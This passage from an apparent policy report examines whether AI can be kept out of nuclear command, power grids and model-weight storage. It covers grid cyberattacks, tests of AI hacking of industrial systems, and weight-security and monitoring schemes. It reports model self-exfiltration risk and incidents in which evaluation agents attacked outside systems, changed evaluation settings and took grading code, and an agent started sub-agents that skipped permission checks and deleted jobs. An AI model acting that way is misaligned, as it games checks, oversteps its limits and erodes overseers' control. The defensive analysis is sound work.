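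A ban on AI throughout NC3 would give up that benefit. But one participant at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable pointed out that the slowness of diplomats and other human channels can also calm a crisis, because the delay lets both sides act with more restraint. AI may therefore do harm if it speeds up the exchange of threats, even though it helps if it speeds up the discovery that an alarm is false.

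The time leaders have to decide also depends on what the other side's AI can do. Shanahan warns that AI able to track mobile missile launchers and submarines could make a country fear losing its weapons in a first strike. Leaders who fear that have more reason to launch early, even if their own command system contains no AI.

One compromise would be to let AI cast doubt on an alarm, but never raise one or increase confidence in one. It could report that a sensor is faulty or that a heat signature doesn't match any known missile. An AI error or a hijacked model then couldn't create a false warning of an attack.

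The rule would be harder to follow than it seems, because an alarm is more likely to be real if the AI doesn't object to it. Suppose the AI catches nine out of ten false alarms and never questions a real one. If an alarm had a 9% chance of being real, that chance rises to about 50% when the AI raises no objection, just as it would if the warning system gave a tenth as many false alarms. Officers would be right to take the alarm more seriously, but they might again take it too seriously.

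The AI could also mistake a real attack for a false alarm, perhaps because an enemy had learned how to deceive it. The United States could probably tolerate that risk better than a country with only vulnerable land-based missiles, since American submarines could retaliate after an attack. McGuire doubts that such large vessels can stay hidden over the next five to ten years. A government that shared this doubt would be less willing to let AI dismiss a warning.

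## Power grids: whether isolation stops AI-equipped attackers

Fully disconnecting a grid's control systems seems a more reliable way to keep AI out than relying on a human decision, because software can't send commands without a connection. However, many supposedly separate control systems have some link to the outside, and attackers have used such links for more than a decade. AI makes these links easier to find and faster to exploit.

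### Isolation in past attacks

The Stuxnet malware is the classic attack on an isolated plant. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz before security researchers discovered it in 2010. The plant had no internet connection, so people must have carried the malware in, probably on USB sticks or contractors' computers. By outside estimates it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed, and Iran replaced them within months.

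The attackers defeated a real air gap, but at great expense. Nobody could steer the malware once it was inside, so its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, had to learn in advance what equipment the plant used and write software that could work on its own.

Isolation was incomplete in the two best-known attacks on a power grid. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They had spent months in the companies' business networks and used stolen logins to reach the control systems. Staff restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but the companies lacked some of their normal remote control for months.

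A year later, an attack on a transmission substation near Kyiv cut about a fifth of the city's power for around an hour. The control network was again reachable from outside, but this time much of the attack ran automatically. Operators again restored power by switching equipment manually. Both times, this depended on having equipment that could still be worked by hand and staff who knew how to do it.

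Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, has caused no known blackout. American agencies said in 2024 that it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years, apparently so that it could disrupt infrastructure in a conflict. China denies involvement. Most of that access was to business networks, but Dragos (2026), a company that sells security monitoring for operational technology (OT), found a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon inside American pipeline operations. Isolation was incomplete here too, because the group could enter through devices that connect equipment to the mobile phone network. The group then took configuration files and alarm data, and investigated what conditions would shut the process down.

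The attacks on Poland on 29 December 2025 hit systems with different degrees of isolation. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident response team, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms. Each farm had a remote access device that was reachable from the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication. The farms had divided their networks into virtual segments, but the attackers gained administrator rights on the device that kept the segments separate. They damaged controllers and cut communication with the grid companies, although the farms kept generating electricity.

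CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to create a risk of disrupting generation, but that losing the output of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish power system at the time. Polish grid companies typically require wind and solar farms to communicate with them over serial links, an older, simpler type of connection that makes it harder for an attacker to get from a farm into the grid company's network.

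The attackers also tried to erase data across a large heat and power plant serving almost half a million people. They had access to privileged accounts there, but security software on the plant's computers blocked the attempt. That software had flagged a probable theft of credentials months earlier, though CERT Polska could not confirm that the same attackers were responsible.

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how attackers reached its control network through a private mobile network, a service that phone companies sell as separate from the public internet. The isolation failed because a configuration error allowed any device on that private network to contact any other. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system, but operators responded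 quickly and the heat stayed on. CERT Polska found that the same configuration is common in Poland and believes it is widely used abroad.

It is still unclear who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while Dragos and the security company ESET named a different group with moderate confidence. Dragos calls that group ELECTRUM and says it overlaps with Sandworm, which the US government has tied to Russian military intelligence. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Dragos chief executive Lee (2026) also blames ELECTRUM for the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine.

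### What AI adds for the attacker

None of these attacks is known to have depended on AI. But by August 2026, American agencies were warning that unidentified attackers were using AI-written scripts against internet-accessible Siemens industrial controllers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). So far the attackers seemed to be scouting and preparing. The agencies said AI had greatly reduced the skill and time needed to write such scripts, and told operators to take the controllers off the internet.

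That is harder than it sounds, because many owners don't know their controllers are online. Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, told Greig that an outside vendor has often connected the controllers.

Three recent tests suggest how far AI can get once it has a way in:

| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Frenos: 10 models plan attacks on industrial systems | Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts | The models only wrote plans |
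| Booz Allen: models attack equipment in an industrial laboratory | The models met every objective in eight scenarios | They began from an already compromised perimeter when timed |
| UK AI Security Institute: models attack a hardened office network | Two models succeeded in every completed run | Nobody was defending the network |

In the Frenos test, the models received information about a target and had to assemble the steps of an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the researchers made 2,520 attempts. Three other models that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32% of attempts, and the best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, succeeded in 36%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't easily check the comparison.

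Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, let its models act on industrial systems they had not seen before. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models found their way through these systems, adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment. One took just over 16 minutes to get from the compromised perimeter to the control network.

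Despite its name, the British institute's Zero Energy network imitates a research company's offices and has no grid equipment. It had strong protections and no planted route for an attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's Windows protections, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than intended. A real network would also have staff who might notice an attack. But at $168 a run, an attacker with $100,000 could make almost 600 attempts.

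In both tests where the models acted, they had a network connection to attack through. An attack needs a route in, however cheap it is, so we can learn a lot from these results about weak or incomplete isolation but very little about a real air gap.

Cheap, patient searching matters most where isolation is almost complete. Suppose a utility has 200 sites, and each has a 99.5% chance of having no forgotten connection. The chance that all 200 are clean is

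$$0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$$

so the utility probably has at least one. If there is exactly one and a human team has time to examine 20 sites, the team has a 10% chance of looking in the right place. AI agents could examine all 200. A small oversight that used to be fairly safe, because few people would ever look for it, becomes much more dangerous.

AI could also reduce the work needed for an attack like Stuxnet, much of which went into finding unknown flaws and writing reliable malware. Attackers would still need detailed knowledge of the plant and someone to carry the malware in. That makes the theft of plant data more worrying, because disconnecting a plant later doesn't recover what attackers have already copied. Dragos reports that one group it tracks has taken network diagrams, alarm data and process information from industrial companies, and that another spent March to July 2025 scanning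 the components of entire control loops in the United States.

### CI Fortify

CISA, the US cyber security agency, launched a programme called CI Fortify on 5 May 2026 to help operators keep running while cut off. It covers two capabilities, isolation and recovery, according to *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, the water industry's security information network. SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict* says operators should expect that in a conflict the internet and their suppliers may be unreliable and hostile hackers may already be inside their control networks. They should be able to deliver essential services in isolation for weeks or months. Recovery means keeping good documentation and backups, and rehearsing how to rebuild damaged systems or run them by hand.

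According to DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026), CISA's Matthew Rogers says the programme is about what to do when cybersecurity fails. CISA did not design it specifically to keep out AI, and a severed link stops a human intruder as well as an AI agent.

On 28 July, CISA and ASD’s ACSC and their partners published detailed advice on isolation, with six steps:

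1. Identify the smallest set of systems and networks that can deliver the essential service.
2. Identify the customers who matter most, such as hospitals or military bases, and decide how much service they need, for example in megawatts.
3. Group systems by how critical they are and how far the operator trusts them.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including those for vendors and neighbouring utilities, and find the points where staff could cut them.
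5. Build the separation, and remove hidden dependencies such as shared logins, storage or clock signals.
6. Write a plan for disconnecting in stages, and test it.

The second step makes the task easier because a company that only has to keep hospitals and water pumps running may be able to isolate a much smaller system than a company trying to maintain normal service.

The agencies' five-stage example plan for a fictitious transmission company first restricts remote access (stages 1 and 2), then the links between OT and other systems (stage 3), and ends with complete isolation. Managers should decide beforehand what would trigger each stage. Staff should test the isolation of all vital systems together, because a partial test can miss dependencies. They should also keep a paper copy of the plan.

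Applied to the past attacks, the plan would have helped in most cases if someone had acted early enough. These judgments are inferences from the published accounts:

| Attack | First stage likely to cut the route | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | None | People carried the malware in |
| Ukraine, 2015 | 1 | Attackers could look for another route from the business network |
| Ukraine, 2016 | 3 at the latest | Malware already inside could still run |
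| Polish wind and solar farms | 1 | Owners would lose their own remote access to unstaffed sites |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant | 3, if staff recognised the mobile network as an outside link | Staff might have thought it was already private |

Disconnecting early enough is difficult. If an attacker's AI can get from the perimeter to the control network in 16 minutes, utilities that wait until staff notice something odd in the control room may disconnect too late. They could react to earlier signs, such as a break-in at a vendor or rising international tension, but they would then disconnect more often for attacks that never come.

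Isolation also has limited value against an intruder who is already inside. It stops the intruder from sending new commands and makes it safer to rebuild infected machines, but it doesn't remove malware set to run on a certain date. Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security company Xage, told SecurityWeek that isolation "on its own is not enough" if a company lacks control within its network. Xage has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells products that provide such control, but the 2016 attack supports it.

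### Running a grid while cut off

Some grid functions work well in isolation. The governor on a generator measures frequency at the machine itself, so it can respond to a power shortage without a network. But automatic generation control needs communications across its whole region. If those links went down, the governors would slow the fall in frequency, but staff would have to correct the remaining imbalance by phoning power stations. That could work for a while, though it would be harder on a system with thousands of small solar and wind farms than on one with a few dozen large plants.

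The agencies acknowledge that isolation carries three risks of its own. Isolated systems miss security patches, outsiders can see less of what is happening in them, and staff rely more on removable media, which may carry malware. The machines that check USB sticks for malware may not get updates either. Isolation therefore blocks attacks over the network but increases the use of removable media, which is how Stuxnet got in.

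Missed patches matter less while the plant is disconnected, because remote attackers can't reach the flaws, but they matter a great deal on the day it reconnects. With AI finding flaws as quickly as it did in Project Glasswing, a plant cut off for three months could reconnect with many published flaws still unpatched. Staff would need to patch or shield the most exposed machines before restoring the links.

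Few organisations seem ready for a long interruption. *New report urges stronger OT security…* (The IT Nerd, 2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisation could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, while CI Fortify aims for weeks or months. The figure probably understates readiness for isolation, since automatic controllers can keep working inside a disconnected network. It is more relevant to an attack that destroys the controllers, as in Poland, and leaves people to run the plant by hand.

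John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that some old systems can't be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. He called the usual recommendations great advice that utilities needed 15 or 20 years ago. His criticism is more about how quickly utilities can isolate their systems than about the value of doing so. The agencies also expect isolation to take time and money, and they treat each link removed as a gain.

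### Sites that have to stay connected

A power company can't put a fence around its whole control system, because its substations may be hundreds of kilometres apart and many have no staff. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) notes that complete physical isolation at every site isn't feasible for many utilities, but CISA (2026) still calls physical isolation the most risk-effective solution.

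A utility that owns its cables can reserve a pair of optical fibres for vital systems. If a utility has to use a phone company's network, the agencies advise treating that network as hostile and encrypting everything that crosses it. They regard virtual segments as minimally effective and acceptable only as a temporary measure, which fits what happened at the Polish farms. Encryption is stronger because an attacker who controls the phone company's equipment still can't read the traffic or forge a valid command without the keys. The attacker could cut the link, however, so each site needs a way to operate without it.

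By late 2026, AI had raised doubts about some of the mathematics behind encryption. In November, Anthropic published a new attack, found by one of its models, on certain problems related to those used in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The attack needs a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the American standards for this type of encryption. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to those standards. NIST, which publishes the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

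The Record (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cyber security agency had confirmed separate, unpublished discoveries about the encryption that organisations use today. American officials urged a faster move to the newer standards that week, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A utility can't tell from those statements whether its own links are affected.

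For a grid, forged commands are a bigger danger than lost secrecy. An attacker who records a substation's traffic now and decodes it in ten years will mostly learn about old breaker operations, but one who can defeat the protection while the link is in use may be able to operate the breakers. The agencies' advice to put encryption in a dedicated device, separate from the OT equipment, helps because a utility can replace that device fairly quickly if its encryption becomes unsafe, whereas the controller behind it may stay in service for 20 years. Physically disconnecting the most important sites avoids the problem altogether, because it leaves no link to attack.

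### AI monitoring on networks that few people watch

Supporters of AI-based defence would rather detect intruders inside OT networks than depend on keeping them out, but most of these networks don't collect the data an AI system would need. Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring.

Other figures are higher. Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* says 30% of OT networks have visibility, and Dragos' *Launched*, the announcement of that review, says 46% of its assessments found adequate monitoring. A SANS survey that Dragos summarises found that 49% had detection designed for OT, with much weaker coverage at the lower Purdue levels, nearest the equipment. The figures probably differ because they use different definitions and samples. Organisations that pay for an assessment or answer a security survey are likely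 to be better protected than average. Dragos has a commercial interest in the problem looking large, but even by its most favourable figure, more than half of the assessed organisations lacked adequate monitoring.

Thirty percent of the cases Dragos investigated in 2025 began when someone noticed that operations seemed wrong, without an alert from a detection system. In many of those cases, nobody had recorded the data that would show whether an attacker was involved. A better AI model can't make up for that missing data. The utility first has to install sensors, store the traffic and learn what normal operation looks like.

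Monitoring seems to help where it exists. Dragos says organisations with comprehensive visibility contained ransomware in their OT within 5 days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Some of the difference may come from larger budgets and better staff, which organisations with full monitoring probably also have. Even five days is far too slow against an attacker who needs 16 minutes, although that figure comes from a laboratory test and isn't directly comparable with ransomware cases.

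Automatic response could close that gap, but it is at an early stage. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a learning agent that researchers at Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology built to respond to intrusions. Their test network had three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks. The agent uses six counts of network traffic to estimate how far an intruder has got, and it can reset a machine, renew its passwords and change its address. The best version did almost as well as one with complete information about the network.

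However, that version relied on a description of how the attacker behaves, which a real utility wouldn't have. The researchers collected 40,000 measurements of 30 seconds each over 14 days and used a simplified model, because a full model of even this small network would have needed about 100 million measurements, or 95 years at the same rate. They haven't tested the agent on other networks or types of attack, and its resets can briefly interrupt the process it protects. The estimate of how far an intruder has got may be more useful for now than the automatic resets, because a utility could simply show it to an operator.

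### Using both

Isolation and AI monitoring are strong against different threats:

| Threat | Isolation | AI monitoring inside OT |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attacker, human or AI, looking for a way in | Strong if staff have cut every link | Helps if someone or something responds in time |
| Intruder already inside who needs a connection | Stops new commands | Can reveal the intruder |
| Malware inside that runs by itself | Weak | May spot unusual behaviour |
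| Infected USB stick | Weak, and staff use more of them | May spot unusual behaviour |
| Forgotten or misconfigured link | Fails until staff find it | Can reveal traffic that shouldn't exist |

Monitoring can therefore make up for some of the main weaknesses of isolation. The agencies already tell operators to watch for unexpected connections after they disconnect, and AI could help with that. Before a crisis, it could also work out which systems depend on one another, using copies of network records instead of a live connection to the equipment. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that American officials use AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another.

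The two approaches conflict when the monitoring runs off-site. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises companies on CI Fortify, says operators should plan to lose all remote monitoring, cloud tools and vendor support. A utility whose AI runs in a distant data centre would lose that monitoring when it disconnected, which is when it would most need to look for intruders already inside. It could instead run a smaller model on its own computers and feed it plant data through a data diode. Like the plant's other systems, that model would miss updates during a long isolation. Lee's advice to stay able to operate without AI applies to defensive AI too.

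Giving the AI power to disconnect equipment is harder to reconcile with isolation, because the AI would need a path to the controls. A reasonable compromise would let it immediately cut the link between the business network and the control network, but not operate generators or breakers. A false alarm would then mean some lost data and inconvenience, provided the utility had practised running without that link. Physical limits like those Idaho National Laboratory recommends, such as a mechanical trip on a turbine, would still protect the equipment if both the isolation and the AI failed.

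A small utility that can't afford all of this should probably start by finding its outside connections and removing or securing them. Dragos says 73% of the incidents it has responded to involved stolen logins for remote access, and every wind and solar farm attacked in Poland had a remote access device exposed to the internet. Closing those routes requires no AI and helps against both human and AI attackers.

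## Model weights: whether AI developers can keep AI away from them

A power grid can run without machine learning, but the only reason to store a model's weights is to run an AI system. A developer therefore can't keep AI away from the weights the way a utility can keep it out of a substation. The developer can try to stop people and AI agents from copying or changing the weights except through a few routes it controls. These restrictions have to apply to the model itself as well as to outsiders.

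### What a thief or an escaping model would gain

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda. The resulting weights are a set of files. Anyone who stole them could modify the model or sell access to it at negligible extra cost, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is running.

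A thief can also retrain a stolen model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The company's other safeguards, such as blocking those requests and suspending the accounts that send them, don't affect a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice.

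The other danger is that the model itself could evade correction. Developers correct a model by retraining it, restricting it or switching it off. If a model copied its weights to a computer outside the company, the developer could correct only its own copy. If a model could change its weights, or the training data for its successor, it might preserve behaviour that the developer was trying to remove. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among eight ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe.

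The company's August report argued that it would catch such an attempt. As Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the argument in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, a model would have to think about escaping so often that monitors would catch it at least once. Mowshowitz was "unconvinced that they can reliably stop future self-exfiltration". The argument depends heavily on how much the monitors read. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the document, says they covered all of the reasoning from some common agent tools but only 0.2% of another type of internal traffic. If a model's plotting filled 100 exchanges of that second type, random sampling would include at least one of them about 18% of the time. For 1,000 exchanges the figure is 86%, so the argument is stronger for long campaigns than for short ones.

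### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Each level of the scale describes the attackers a developer could probably stop. The report also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

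| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

The largest practical step is from SL3, which defends against attackers who want money, to SL4, which defends against governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the RAND report for the view that achieving security against the most capable states could take many years. Developers also lack governments' classified intelligence on threats. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach that level.

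The first detailed specification for it is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff that developers must plan years ahead. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group behind the standard works with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies and chip suppliers. The standard's *Security Architecture Overview* describes several layers:

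1. The developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on an air-gapped network.
2. Within that network, the machines that hold weights sit in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed.
3. A physical limit on outgoing data slows any copying, even if every other measure fails. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives.
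4. The chips decrypt data only internally, so an intruder who controls the host computer can't read the weights.
5. Staff need the strictest vetting to enter unescorted, and they work in pairs.

AI models that run research experiments must do so in confined environments outside the enclaves. This is exclusion in the ordinary sense, because it keeps working AI agents away from the machines where they could copy or alter weights.

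Developers can't yet buy everything on the list. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host's main processor for some of their memory protection, and chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware. Current products also can't stop someone from combining permitted operations into one that leaks data. Detecting attacks hidden in outside training data is still an unsolved research problem.

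The standard aims for Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029, and the Security Level 5 Task Force (2026) wants developers to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. But Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, the models most worth stealing could exist a year or more before the buildings and chips meant to protect them.

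### What developers had reached by late 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

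Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair as to the exact rating, but Anthropic's own documents support the general conclusion. In its February report, the company says its protections are meant to stop most non-state attackers, but not state hackers with new attack methods or "sophisticated insiders". It defines these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. An AI agent that works on those systems arguably fits that definition. By August, Anthropic was saying that no frontier developer met the higher standard.

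The February report also lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments, a requirement that a second employee approve access to weights, and a rule that employees' devices run only approved software. Security elsewhere varies. *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, a practice the speaker expected to become rarer. In one framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer promises measures based on RAND's report only "if and when" it sees evidence of dangerous capabilities. The reviewers gave the framework 0% for measurable security thresholds because it had none.

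In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI. Breaking into a company doesn't necessarily give access to its weights, but an intelligence service has far more people than Hacktron and could presumably use similar models.

Anthropic has become more optimistic about isolation. In May 2026 it wrote in its roadmap that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to find out how much productivity its staff would lose under extreme security, and it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put little effort into comparable physical security, so the prototypes were some way from SL5.

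### Why a public service can't have the same protection

A limit on outgoing data is one of the few defences that doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If the link out of the building carries at most 10 gigabytes a day, copying the model takes

$$\frac{10^{12}\times 2\ \text{bytes}}{10^{10}\ \text{bytes per day}} = 200\ \text{days}$$

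The limit works equally well against a foreign agency, a dishonest employee and the model itself. A thief could compress the weights to half a byte each, which would make the model somewhat worse, and finish copying them in 50 days. Someone could also carry 2 terabytes out on a portable drive, so the limit is useful only if guards control what people take in and out.

A limit of 10 gigabytes of outgoing data a day is workable for storage and internal research. If an answer averages 2 kilobytes of text, the limit allows 5 million answers a day, far more than a few thousand researchers could read. But a public service with 100 million daily users who each receive 20 answers would send out 4 terabytes a day, twice the size of the model. An attacker who could hide stolen data in 1% of that traffic would have all the weights in 50 days.

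A public service also needs many copies of this model, perhaps thousands if the service is large. If one chip holds 200 gigabytes, each copy needs at least ten chips. According to *CloakLM*, training tends to take place on purpose-built clusters, while serving uses rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites. In February 2026 Anthropic served its main models both directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so its security depended partly on those three companies.

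Separate limits for each group of machines would help. If 10,000 groups share the 4 terabytes equally, each can send 400 megabytes a day, and an attacker who controlled one group would need 5,000 days to copy the model through it. Controlling 100 groups would cut that to 50 days. But the groups probably run the same software, so one flaw could give an attacker control of all of them.

Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a service's answers come from a specific set of weights. It could reveal that someone had swapped in an altered model. It might also catch stolen data hidden in answers, since those answers should differ from what the model would have produced.

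Isolation is already possible for a small enough group of users. Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for American national security work, runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a clearance and works from an approved network. In February 2026 Anthropic did not monitor their use of it. Isolating a service can therefore prevent the developer from seeing misuse, although the customer may do the monitoring instead.

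A developer could keep its strongest model isolated and sell weaker ones, but this works only if the public models have different weights. Anthropic's generally available Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5. The main difference is that separate classifiers block more requests to Fable 5. A thief who copied the weights from a Fable 5 server would get Mythos 5 without the classifiers.

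Outsiders can obtain some of a model's value without its weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In its August report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts and noticeably improves the other model at risky tasks. At 100 kilobytes each, those transcripts total 1 gigabyte, a tenth of what the limit above allows in a day. Anthropic defends against distillation in ways such as paraphrasing some of a model's visible reasoning, but it expects that closing such routes will make stealing weights more attractive.

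### AI already writes the code around the weights

Exclusion can also mean keeping AI from writing a critical system's software. It is too late for the leading developers to adopt that as a general rule. In August 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) took that figure from a securities filing, which also put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

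Those totals don't separate the code that protects weights from other code. But Anthropic's roadmap says that developers increasingly rely on models for "high-stakes code", so models probably write at least some of the code that protects weights.

Human review can't restore the oversight developers had when people wrote the code. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and now contributes 4,500 using AI. A colleague who reads carefully at 300 lines an hour would need 15 hours to check one day's work. Reviewers therefore have to check only a sample, rely on automatic tests or ask another AI. If that AI is a version of the model that wrote the code, it may miss the same mistakes.

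Agents also run on sensitive machines. Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. The company noticed because of the deletions. It thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it had no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though the company still doesn't monitor all use of its sensitive clusters.

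### The July 2026 incidents at OpenAI

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). The models had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation scored them. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), on 19 July five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code.

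The agents crossed boundaries that were supposed to contain them, even though they were seeking only their scores. The episode involved research computers and grading code rather than model weights, and METR's conclusion about motive counts against reading it as an attempt to escape. The changed settings also matter, because an agent that alters tests can influence future weights without opening the files if the developer uses the results to decide how to train a model. A rule that protects only the stored weights would not prevent this.

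OpenAI said in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). It paused some training for two weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic's first incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its failure. Anthropic has since moved 150 product engineers to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

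### Which parts a developer could still reserve for people

A developer that can't keep AI-written code out of its company could still keep AI agents out of the enclaves that hold its model weights. The SL5 standard allows this because its signing rule concerns whether someone has tested the code, regardless of who wrote it. Agents could write and test software outside the enclaves, and people would decide which software goes in. This would slow down researchers who use agents to repair training runs in progress.

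The developer could also have people write and check a small core by hand, which might include the programs that sign code and grant access to weights, and whatever limits outgoing data. These programs can be short enough for a few engineers to understand completely. The data limit is the best candidate because the developer can build it into hardware, like the mechanical trip on a turbine. Human approval is harder to protect in this way. Requiring two employees to agree achieves little if each lets an agent use their account, or if both approve a request because the same AI summary describes it as routine.

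Anthropic also plans to use AI for defence. By January 2027, it wants to have central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. The AI would need to read the records but not the weights, so Anthropic could still keep agents out of the enclaves.

Research knowledge is much harder to keep from AI than weights are. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the techniques used to build models, and notes that these can't be isolated as a single file. They are spread over code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation can reveal some of them. An AI that helps design the next model has to know many of these techniques. A developer can keep that AI away from the finished weights, but if it escaped with the research, it could help someone else train a similar model.

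## What exclusion costs

An AI company that keeps AI agents away from its model weights slows down the researchers who rely on those agents. Owners of other critical systems may also lose efficiency when they exclude AI, because people do work that AI could do faster. They may lose protection too, because AI might have caught a fault or an intruder. They also have to pay for what they need to run without AI, mainly trained staff and separate equipment. Most of the public evidence on these three drawbacks comes from power grids.

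### Outage review in California

Power stations and transmission lines need maintenance, and a grid operator has to make sure too much equipment isn't out of service at once. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Its staff check every request to take equipment out of service.

*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) gives the fullest account of how AI helps grid operators. Khuhro is a senior executive at OATI, which built the system with CAISO and sells it as Genie. Each day CAISO receives more than 500 new outage requests for power stations and 200 for transmission equipment, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Reviewing the requests takes analysts about 40 hours per outage day, or roughly three and a half minutes per request.

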